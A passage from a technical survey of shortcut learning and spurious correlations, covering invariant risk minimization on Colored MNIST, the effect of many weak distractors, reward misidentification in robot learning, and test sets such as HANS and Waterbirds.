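Partial exposure adds purple circles. A learner that looks for the simplest sufficient rule still does not need shape, because colour alone predicts every label. ID3, for instance, would split on colour, which has an information gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.31 for shape. But a learner that classifies by similarity to known examples now gets conflicting evidence, since the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps. *Exemplar bias* is zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy, and it is zero for a purely rule-based learner.

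Neural networks showed exemplar bias in all three settings that Dasgupta and colleagues tested. When classifying points in a plane, where the two features were equally easy to learn, the networks had more exemplar bias than a linear model, which had none, but less than a method that classifies by similarity, which had a lot. Wider networks had more exemplar bias.

On film reviews, the label was the sentiment and the distractor was whether the review contained the word "film", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. A small recurrent network scored 19.7% on the test combination in the cue-conflict condition, a feature-level bias of −0.3. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition, where it had never seen the word in training, but 30.1% after partial exposure, where it had seen the word only in reviews with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Its exemplar bias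 was therefore 0.54.

On photographs of faces, exemplar bias appeared even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn, and the size of the network made no difference. Discarding training data could therefore improve accuracy on blond men. Removing all the blond women raised it from 60.2% to 75.1% when the network had to recognise gender, and removing the men with other hair colours raised it from 49.8% to 68.2% when the network had to recognise blond hair.

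The linear correlation between colour and shape under partial exposure is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues found that other training sets with the same correlation gave much higher accuracy on the test combination, close to the zero-shot level. In one of these sets, the distractor appeared in 82.5% of one class and 25% of the other.

The partial-exposure mixture is the only one without green circles that gives a correlation of 0.58, so every other mixture with that correlation includes some. The higher accuracy in that comparison is therefore unsurprising, since the learner has seen the test combination during training. The result does show that it matters which combinations the learner has seen, and that the correlation doesn't capture this.

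In the running example, C's information gain also depends on how its mismatches are split between the classes. At q = 0.75, the gain is 0.186 bits if mismatches are equally likely in both classes, 0.339 bits if they are all in the negative class (because C = 0 then guarantees label 0), and 0.265 bits if they are all in the positive class. A tester should therefore report how often C is 1 in each class and whether its mismatches cover all the combinations of causal features.

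### Invariant risk minimization and Colored MNIST

A tester can also give the distractor a different strength in each of several environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that uses these differences to look for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a binary label. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the final label in 90% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

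Suppose a model estimates how likely label 1 is. If it uses only the digit, the right estimate for a digit from 5 to 9 is 75% in both training environments. If it uses only the colour, the right estimate for the colour that goes with label 1 is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single estimate is best in both. If it uses both features, the right estimates still differ, at 96.4% and 92.3% when digit and colour both point to label 1. A useful prediction can be best in both environments only if it uses the digit alone.

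Finding such a representation exactly is hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty grows if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in any environment, because the model is then not the best one for that environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
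| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ordinary model evidently relied mostly on colour. IRM scored close to the model that was given no colour information.

In Colored MNIST, 25% label noise makes colour a better predictor than the digit in both training environments, so a method has to give up training accuracy to ignore colour. Results on Colored MNIST therefore don't carry over directly to a rule-induction task with clean labels, where the true rule always predicts the label correctly.

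Training for the worst environment instead of the average does not solve the problem either. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the losses, so a feature that is useful in every training environment remains useful. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports the worst-case error when the link between colour and label changes, using a later version of the experiment. It was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for a method that trains for the worst group and 0.65 for IRM, all worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

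### The dispute over tuning

The main objection to the original result is to how the researchers chose IRM's settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the researchers chose among these trials using accuracy in the test environment as well as the training environments, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. This gave IRM a considerable advantage.

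*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the choice matters by giving each method 20 random settings and testing on each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
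| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings, as the design of the data would suggest. When colour matches 80% or 90% of the labels, a model that uses colour has the highest held-out accuracy in those environments, so choosing settings by that accuracy counteracts the penalty. IRM can find a model that ignores colour, but someone who does not already know that colour is the distractor may not be able to identify that model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that such a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

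### How many environments are needed

Two environments are enough in principle for IRM to rule out reliance on a single binary distractor like colour. Kamath and colleagues proved this for a simplified Colored MNIST with one bit for the digit and one for the colour. If colour agrees with the label at a different rate in each environment, only predictors that ignore colour satisfy the exact version of IRM.

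With several distractors, two environments may not be enough to rule out a shortcut. Suppose C1 matches the label in 90% of examples in the first environment and 80% in the second, while C2 matches it in 80% and then 90%. Suppose also that both labels are equally common and the two distractors' mismatches are independent given the label. Each distractor's relationship to the label changes between environments, but the relationship between the label and the number of distractors equal to 1 stays the same. In both environments, the label is 1 in 97.3% of examples where C1 and C2 are both 1, and in half of those where exactly one of them is 1. A predictor that follows the distractors when they agree and guesses otherwise is therefore right 85% of the time in each environment. If label noise limits prediction from the causal features to 75% accuracy, an invariance method would select this shortcut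 instead. Adding a third environment where both distractors match the label 90% of the time would show that the shortcut is not invariant, because the 97.3% would become 98.8%.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that for linear models with normally distributed features and unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of non-causal features. Otherwise it relies on the non-causal features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. With 30 such dimensions, IRM would need at least 31 environments.

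Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a stricter condition for linear models, which requires more environments as the number of parameters in the representation grows, but noted that two were often enough in their experiments. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even many environments may not help unless they roughly cover the test conditions. Without that coverage, some predictor will look almost perfectly invariant in training but behave like an ordinary model elsewhere, with accuracy close to zero when the correlation reverses.

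The environments also have to differ in how strongly the distractor predicts the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments vary something else. The difference in strength must also be large enough to measure. With 100 examples per environment, the gap between agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.8 is only about two standard errors, while the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 is almost four.

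Adding environments does not always fix the practical version of IRM. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit matches 90% of the labels, and colour matches 80% in one environment and 75% in the other. The models output a number between −1 and 1. When the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, the exact version of IRM outputs 0.80, ordinary training 0.45 and the practical version 0.29. All three predict the class that the digit points to, but the practical version gives colour more weight than the other two do. With colour reversed, its loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the exact version. Adding any number of environments in which colour matched more than 72% of the labels did not change the model that the practical version produced. The failure was milder in neural networks trained on images, where IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

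A further problem is that correlations measured in real samples always vary a little by chance. Kamath and colleagues shifted the rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, and a strict version of the penalty then rejected every predictor except one that always outputs zero. A weaker penalty tolerates this noise, but they knew of no principled way to set its weight.

More recent versions of Colored MNIST use more training environments. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes one with six, each with 5,000 examples. The published probabilities imply that colour agrees with the label at rates of about 0.89, 0.82 and 0.74 in the first three.

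*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) adds a variant where colour directly affects the label, by an amount that differs between environments. Colour is then a causal feature even though its relationship with the label is unstable, so a tester who classified every unstable feature as a distractor would misclassify it.

Pairs of examples that differ only in the distractor provide more direct evidence. In its Colored MNIST experiment, *GRIT* (2025) adds 256 such pairs to the usual two training environments, and each pair shows the same digit in both colours. The pairs show the learner which feature to ignore, but whoever makes them must already know which feature is the distractor.

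## Setting how many distractors there are

A learner that ignores one distractor with an agreement rate of 0.6 may still rely on 32 of them, because together they predict the label much better than any one does alone. Adding distractors also gives the learner more possible rules to search through and, in a small training set, makes it more likely that some features match the labels by chance. Raising the number of distractors, D, while keeping q fixed therefore changes several things at once.

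### Pooled evidence

Suppose that each of D distractors matches the label with probability q, and that their mismatches are independent given the label. A learner can then predict the label by majority vote. For odd D, the vote's accuracy is the probability that more than half of the distractors match:

Σ (D choose k) q^k (1 − q)^(D − k), summed over every k greater than D/2

For even D, half of the term for k = D/2 is added, because the learner has to guess when the vote is tied.

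| Agreement rate of each distractor | D = 1 | D = 8 | D = 16 | D = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 61% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 93% | 98% | 99.9% |

In the running example, each distractor at q = 0.6 has only about a quarter of A0's information gain, but 32 of them together are right about 87% of the time. That is better than the rule "A0 AND A1", which is right 81.25% of the time.

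Only some learners can use this evidence. Naive Bayes and logistic regression add up the contributions of many features, so they can easily represent a vote. A DNF rule for "at least 17 of these 32 features are 1" needs a separate clause for every set of 17, or 565,722,720 clauses. A greedy tree would also start with A0, because it compares features one at a time. Many weak distractors are therefore a much harder test for a linear model or a neural network than for a rule learner.

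The effect appears in the first step of gradient descent. Suppose a model has one causal feature that always equals the label and 32 distractors that each agree with the label at rate q = 0.6, all coded as −1 or +1. With a step size of 1, the causal weight becomes 0.5 and each distractor's weight becomes 0.1. The model is then right on 98% of examples like the training data. If q falls to 0.4 for every distractor, the model is wrong on about 60% of examples. With only one such distractor, the model would make no errors in either case.

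All these figures hold only if the distractors are independent. If the 32 distractors are eight features each appearing four times, the vote is only as accurate as a vote of eight distractors, or 71% at q = 0.6. A tester who generates distractors from a shared source should measure the vote's accuracy instead of relying on the formula.

### Chance matches

Distractors can mislead a learner even when they carry no information. A feature set by coin flips matches the label on at least 18 of 24 training examples with probability 1.13%. A learner that can negate features can also use one that mismatches on at least 18, which doubles the probability to 2.27%. With 32 such features, the chance that at least one meets either condition is 1 − (1 − 0.0227)^32, or about 52%. That feature, negated if necessary, would have an apparent agreement rate of at least 0.75, like the distractor in CorrAL.

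| Coin-flip features | Chance of a 75% match or mismatch, 24 examples | The same, 48 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| 8 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 52% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 95% | 9% |

Doubling the number of examples helps much more than halving the number of features. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. The chance that any of D coin-flip features matches or mismatches on a share of at least 0.5 + β of m examples is at most 2D·e^(−2β²m), so ln(2D/δ)/(2β²) examples are enough to keep it below a chosen probability δ. For a 75% share (β = 0.25) and δ = 0.05, that is 58 examples for 32 features and 85 for 1,000.

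Decision trees are more vulnerable to distractors than the size of the training set suggests, because each split leaves fewer examples in each branch. In a branch with eight examples, the chance that at least one of 32 coin-flip features matches or mismatches all eight labels is 22%. Kohavi and John ran C4.5 on Monk1, an artificial problem with three causal and three irrelevant features. The resulting tree had 15 tests, five of them on irrelevant features. Its error was 24.3%, compared with 11.1% when C4.5 received only the three causal features.

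They collected similar results for other learners. Methods that classify by similarity to stored examples also get worse quickly as irrelevant features are added, and the storage needed by one of them, IB3, grew exponentially. Naive Bayes loses accuracy very slowly with irrelevant features but can lose it quickly with correlated ones, because it counts the same evidence several times. In principle, extra features can never hurt a learner that knows the full distribution of the data, so all these losses come from limited data or an imperfect learning method.

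A classifier can be accurate even if it uses many useless features. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) showed this with a simulation that had 1,000 weakly predictive features, each matching or mismatching the label 60% of the time, and 99,000 coin-flip features. The learner had 100 training examples and took a vote among the features whose match or mismatch rate in training exceeded some threshold. The most accurate votes were right over 90% of the time, and the features in them were overwhelmingly coin flips.

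A rough calculation reproduces this. At a 60% threshold, about 540 predictive features and 5,600 coin-flip features enter the vote. The coin flips mostly cancel out, and the vote is right about 92% of the time. At a 70% threshold, only about 25 predictive features and 8 coin flips remain, and accuracy drops to about 81%.

Helmbold and Long also proved that, assuming independence, if k of the n voting features match the label with probability 0.5 + γ and the rest are coin flips, the error is at most e^(−2γ²k²/n). The exponent depends on the square of the number of predictive features, while adding coin-flip features only increases n.

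In this work, a feature can be predictive without being causal. If the 1,000 weak features are distractors, the same calculation describes a learner that reaches 92% through a shortcut spread over hundreds of features, with too few examples to identify any one of them reliably. Checking features one at a time for a suspicious correlation would probably not reveal the shortcut.

### The cost of searching

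More features also mean more possible rules, and some learners need far more extra examples than others as a result. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced Winnow, an algorithm that needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Winnow takes one example at a time, predicts its label, and then receives the correct label. In its simplest version, each of the n features starts with a weight of 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the features that are 1 in the example, and predicts label 1 if the total exceeds n/2. It changes weights only after a mistake, and only for the features that are 1 in that example. It doubles those weights if it wrongly predicted 0, and sets them to 0 if it wrongly predicted 1.

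Suppose that the true rule joins k of the features with OR. Winnow then makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, whatever the examples and their order. The proof counts the two kinds of mistake:

- Winnow never sets a causal feature's weight to zero, because it does this only when the label is 0, and then all k causal features are 0.
- Each doubling step doubles at least one causal weight. A weight above n/2 is enough to make Winnow predict 1, so no weight can double more than log₂ n times. There are therefore at most k log₂ n doubling steps.
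- The weights add up to n at the start. A doubling step adds at most n/2 to this total and a zeroing step removes at least n/2. The total cannot become negative, so there are at most two more zeroing steps than doubling steps.

The true rule in the running example also contains ANDs, which Littlestone handles by giving Winnow a new feature for every clause of up to two literals. The four causal features produce 33 such clauses, and the bound is 22 mistakes. Adding 32 distractors raises the number of clauses to 2,593 and the bound to 47. With 1,000 distractors there are about two million clauses, but the bound is only 85.

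The bound also holds for predictive distractors, but it limits only mistakes, not reliance on distractors. If C always equals the label, Winnow can stop making mistakes while C still has a large weight. Features that match in every example always have equal weights, so a causal feature can never outweigh its copy. This version needs clean labels, because one wrong label can permanently remove a causal feature. A second version is more robust because it divides weights instead of setting them to zero.

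Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, found a similar contrast between two common ways of keeping a model's weights small. L1 regularization penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization penalises the sum of their squares. If a few features are enough for good predictions, the number of examples that logistic regression needs with L1 grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With L2, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, even if only one feature matters.

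The proof for L1 counts how many meaningfully different models the penalty allows. If the absolute weights add up to at most B, a limited set of models can approximate all the others on the training data. The logarithm of that set's size grows only with log n, and so does the number of examples needed to make training performance a reliable guide for every model the penalty allows.

The argument about L2 uses rotation. Rotating the input space leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so a learner with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions before and after. Some rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary in n dimensions need a number of examples proportional to n. Rotating such a problem can make its label depend on the first feature alone, but the learner still needs as many examples as before. Ng notes that the argument also covers neural networks trained by backpropagation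 from symmetric random weights, but not decision trees that test one feature at a time. The result doesn't give an exact number for binary data, because it concerns the worst case and a rotated table of 0s and 1s is no longer binary.

Ng's experiments match the theory. With 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error with L1 stayed low even at 1,000 features, while the error with L2 quickly approached 50%.

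The extra features in these proofs and experiments were not useful for prediction, but L1 and L2 penalties also treat predictive distractors differently. In the earlier example, the causal feature is always right and the distractors have q = 0.6. A weight of 1 on the causal feature gives an average score of 1 in the right direction, with a penalty of 1 under either L1 or L2. Producing the same average score from distractors alone gives an L1 penalty of 5, however many there are, but an L2 penalty of only 25/D, which is 0.78 for 32 distractors. With more than 25 distractors, spreading small weights over them therefore gives a lower L2 penalty than using the causal feature, although they fit the data less well because their score varies between examples.

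Irrelevant features also cause problems for feature selection. In an earlier paper, *On Feature Selection*, Ng analysed methods that choose a subset of features by its accuracy on held-out data, like the ones Kohavi and John used on CorrAL. With many irrelevant features, the main source of error is overfitting to the held-out data, because a search over enough subsets will find one that scores well by luck.

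### Removing distractors from a reward model

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of removing distractors step by step in an experiment on robots. In preference-based reward learning, a model sees pairs of recorded attempts at a task, with each pair labelled to show which attempt was better, and learns a score that predicts these labels. A robot is then trained to maximise the score. Tien, He and colleagues generated the labels from a known reward formula, so they knew which inputs were causal.

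In one task, Reacher, a simulated two-part arm has to touch a target. The true reward depends on five input numbers, which describe the distance to the target and the force applied. Another eight inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, are distractors. With all eight distractors present, the model trained on 52,326 labelled pairs predicted 96.6% of new preferences correctly. But a robot trained on the model's score succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot had learned to fold its arm and spin, because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

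Tien and colleagues then removed the distractors incrementally, using a smaller training set. The robot's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. This trend probably reflects more than their number, because distractors differ in strength and each result also depends on which ones remain. For example, without the joint speeds, the model can't reward spinning directly.

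In a second task, where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, removing the 21 distractor inputs did not help. The main problem was how the model used a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Almost all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always better, and the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. Reducing D to zero therefore doesn't guarantee the right rule, because a learner can use a causal feature in the wrong way. In a third task, scratching an itch, the robot still failed without distractors until the researchers added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch.

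### Several shortcuts at once

When a learner relies on several distractors, suppressing one can make it rely more on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite images of city cars and country cars that the learner must tell apart. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The two are independent given the label, so both conflict with it in only 0.25% of training images, or about 20 of the 8,000 reported in the paper's supplement.

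A network with ordinary training scored 97.6% on data like its training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background conflicted with the label, by 11.2 points when only the object did, and by 69.2 points when both did. Testing each shortcut separately would have badly underestimated the problem, because the network could still use the other shortcut to get the right answer.

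The researchers then applied methods that use labels for one shortcut to reduce reliance on it. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points. Group DRO trains for the worst-performing group, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 |
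| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | None (2.5-point gain) |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Gradient starvation helps explain this, since each shortcut reduces the error that drives learning of the other. For example, suppose two distractors have q = 0.95 and are each coded as −1 or +1, while the causal feature is always right but has values of only −0.2 and +0.2. In the second training step, the weight of one distractor grows by 0.26 if the other is also predictive, and by 0.34 if the tester has balanced the other so that it no longer predicts the label. The causal feature is still hard to use, so the remaining shortcut replaces much of what the balanced one contributed to the prediction.

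Methods that try to infer the shortcut from the network's early predictions have a further problem, because the network learns different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With predictions from the first pass, one such method, EIIL, reduced the loss from a conflicting background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a conflicting object to 24.7. With predictions from the second pass, the losses were 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object. Similarly, Lim and colleagues found that their measure of availability cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another one.

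Some of the smaller effects in the study are less convincing. The test set has only 500 images, so about 125 have a conflicting background and a matching object. An accuracy near 82% on these has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Li and colleagues count a method as strengthening the background shortcut when the loss rises from 15.3 to 16.0 points, which could easily be chance, unlike the changes of 15 points or more in the table. Their own method reduced the losses to 2.1 and 2.7 points, and to 5.9 when both shortcuts conflicted, but it requires knowing in advance what kinds of shortcut are present.

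Adding shortcuts does not always lower accuracy. *MiMu* (2025) compared image classifiers trained with one shortcut and with several, and found that accuracy with several often fell between the accuracies with each one alone. One possible reason is that the network relies less on a strong shortcut when a weaker one is also present, which helps if the test mainly disrupts the stronger one. Few experiments vary the number of distractors and their agreement rate together, although Phua did so when testing his model, the Neural Rule Inducer.

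### Choosing D for a given number of examples

A tester can isolate the effect of the number of distractors by keeping the accuracy of their majority vote constant. The vote is right about 87% of the time with one distractor at q = 0.87, eight at 0.7 or 32 at 0.6. If a learner fails only with 32, the cause is the number of distractors rather than the total evidence they provide. If q instead stays at 0.75 while D rises from 1 to 32, the vote's accuracy rises from 75% to 99.9%. The vote will then usually be right on every example in a training set of 100, which in effect makes it a perfect distractor.

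The number of examples should be large enough that chance matches are rarely as strong as the planted distractors. For 32 distractors and a 5% risk, Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious minimum of 58 examples at q = 0.75 and 358 at q = 0.6. With 1,000 distractors at q = 0.6, the minimum is 530. A test with 24 examples and 32 distractors can still be useful, but a learner may fail it because of a chance match in the sample rather than the planted correlation.

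A control can separate errors caused by the planted correlation from errors caused by the number of distractors. The tester reruns the learner with the same examples and the same number of distractors, D, but sets every distractor by coin flips, and repeats both versions with many random draws. Any loss of accuracy in the control, compared with a run without distractors, comes from chance matches and the larger search. If the learner does much worse on conflict examples with the planted distractors than in the control, the correlation is misleading it.

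## Testing predictions when the correlation is broken

Neither a neural network nor a language model behind an online service has a readable rule that a tester could check for C. The tester can instead change how C relates to the label in the test data and see how this affects the predictions. Five procedures are in use, each needing more control over the data than the last.

### From a simple baseline to matched pairs

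The easiest procedure is to train a simple model on the distractors alone and measure its accuracy, without testing the learner. In the running example with q = 0.9, a model that sees only C scores 90%, compared with 56.25% for always answering 0. The difference is how much accuracy a learner could gain from a shortcut, but it doesn't show that any particular learner uses one. The model also has to be able to combine features nonlinearly, because a linear model would miss two distractors whose XOR predicts the label.

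The tester next uses a test set in which the distractor is randomized, so that it is independent of the label. If the data is in a table, the tester can shuffle the values of C among the test rows. At q = 0.9, C is 1 in 45% of rows, so after shuffling it matches the label in 50.6% of them, which is close enough to half for most purposes.

To make a reversed test set, the tester replaces C with its opposite in every row, which changes the agreement rate from 0.9 to 0.1. Reversing a correlation in text takes more work. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. In the reversed set, the probability fell from 100% for one star to 0% for five. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on ordinary test reviews and 36.4% on reversed ones. When the same word was inserted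 into short texts labelled by emotion, its accuracy was 91.4% on the ordinary set and 20.3% on the reversed one.

The tester can also group the test examples by label and distractor value, which gives four groups in the running example, and report the lowest group accuracy. This requires knowing the distractor's value in every test example and having enough examples in each group. A same-distribution test set of 1,000 examples contains only about 44 with label 1 and C = 0.

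The most demanding procedure uses pairs of examples that differ only in the distractor, as the tool-use study did with its cues. The tester counts how often the learner's answer changes within a pair, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The table shows what six learners would score in the running example, with clean labels.

| Learned rule | Same distribution, q = 0.9 | Randomized | Reversed | Worst combination | Pairs where the answer changes |
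|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A0 AND A1 | 81.25% | 81.25% | 81.25% | 57.1% | 0% |
| C on a random 30% of examples, otherwise the true rule | 97% | 85% | 73% | 70% | 30% |
| (A0 AND A1) OR C | 92.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| A0 if C is 1, otherwise B0 | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.7% | 50% |

If a learner correctly answers a share m of matching examples and a share k of conflict examples, its accuracy at agreement rate r is rm + (1 − r)k, provided the mismatches are spread evenly across the causal features. The randomized score is therefore halfway between the same-distribution and reversed scores. A reversed set is still useful because it contains nine times as many conflict examples as a same-distribution set of the same size, so it measures k more precisely. If q was 1 in training, the tester has to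 construct the conflict examples, as the Redwood project did with its unseen combinations.

The bottom row shows why pairs can be worth the extra effort. That rule's accuracy is the same at every agreement rate, and within each label it is the same whether C is 1 or 0, so no accuracy measure reveals that the rule uses the distractor. But flipping C changes the rule's answer whenever A0 and B0 differ, which is half the time.

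### How many pairs a test needs

If a share p of answers changes, a 95% margin of error of e requires about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/e² pairs.

| Share of answers that change | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
| 30% | 323 | 897 | 8,068 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |

Seeing no changes doesn't show that the rate is zero. A tester needs 299 pairs without a change to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

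Pairs need fewer predictions than separate test sets for the same precision. For the learner that follows C on 30% of examples, accuracy is 24 points lower on the reversed set than on the same-distribution set, and dividing that drop by 0.8 gives 30%. Estimating this percentage to within 5 points would take about 544 labelled examples in each set, or 1,088 predictions in total. With pairs, 646 predictions are enough.

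### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference were relying on shared words. In this task, which SNLI and MNLI use, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right just by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It would then wrongly predict that the same premise entails "The actor was paid by the judge".

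Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of this distractor. The premise may contain all the words of the hypothesis, contain them as an unbroken run, or contain the hypothesis as a complete grammatical unit. For each version they wrote five templates where the premise entails the hypothesis and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. The distractor is therefore present in all 30,000 examples and carries no information about the label.

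BERT and three older models were trained on MNLI, where the distractor carries information. The table shows how often each version of the distractor points to the right label in the MNLI training examples counted, along with BERT's results on HANS.

| Version of the distractor | Right in MNLI | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words shared | 89.2% | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 94.7% | 99% | 4% |
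| Complete grammatical unit | 94.5% | 98% | 16% |

These rates are close to the q = 0.9 of the running example. MNLI contains 261 examples that contradict the word-sharing rule, but 133 of them have a negation in the premise and not in the hypothesis, so a learner could use negation as a second cue to explain those 133 and still keep the word-sharing rule.

BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI test examples. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time. This is visible only when accuracy is split by label, because its overall accuracy of about 55% is close to what guessing would give. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors were not tied to the distractor. Online participants scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% otherwise.

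BERT's accuracy also varied between templates. Among the non-entailment examples with shared words, it was 0% when the subject and object swapped places and 39% for one kind of sentence with "and". A thousand examples from one template are much like one example repeated, so the real margin of error depends more on the number of templates than on the number of examples.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

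Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did something similar for images in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds had a water background and 95% of landbirds had a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In it, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the combinations that are rare in training have plenty of test examples.

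An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background, which is its *worst-group accuracy*. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group in the average by its share of the training set, which makes the average comparable to same-distribution accuracy. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so if they were the worst group, their errors lowered the average by only about half a percentage point.

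The network had correctly classified every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. A network can memorise such conflict examples and still fail on new ones, so those from the training set are useless for this test.

Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on training length and settings. After a single pass through the data, it was 6.7%, while average accuracy was 93.8%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% with standard settings and 86.0% after a single pass. A published worst-group accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

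The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low. If a learner's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups and the tester has 50 examples of each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 86%. Comparing the lowest score with the other groups' scores, and taking group sizes into account, helps the tester avoid reading too much into it.

### How newer models do

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on 3,000 examples of each version in HANS. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 96% to 97% on entailment. On non-entailment, it scored 100% for shared words, 73.5% for unbroken runs and 80.0% for complete units. Llama 2 13B behaved much like BERT, scoring 6.0% on non-entailment for unbroken runs and 0.8% for complete units.

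Adding three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt raised GPT-4 from 80.0% to 92.0% on complete units without entailment, but lowered Llama 2 70B from 34.9% to 1.6%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even one example greatly helped Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters, which did poorly without any. They seem to have drawn the examples from each benchmark's own data, so their HANS prompts may have contained conflict examples, which could explain the difference.

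Those models are from 2023 and 2024. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by removing information the label depends on and leaving the shortcut cues in place. When they deleted all the nouns, the models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

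The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new sentence pairs, most of them either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style than on those without the cues. Deleting the function words that carry such cues, rather than the nouns, reversed this advantage. This is good evidence that current models can use the cues when little else is left, but weaker evidence that they do so in intact sentences, where they may not need them.

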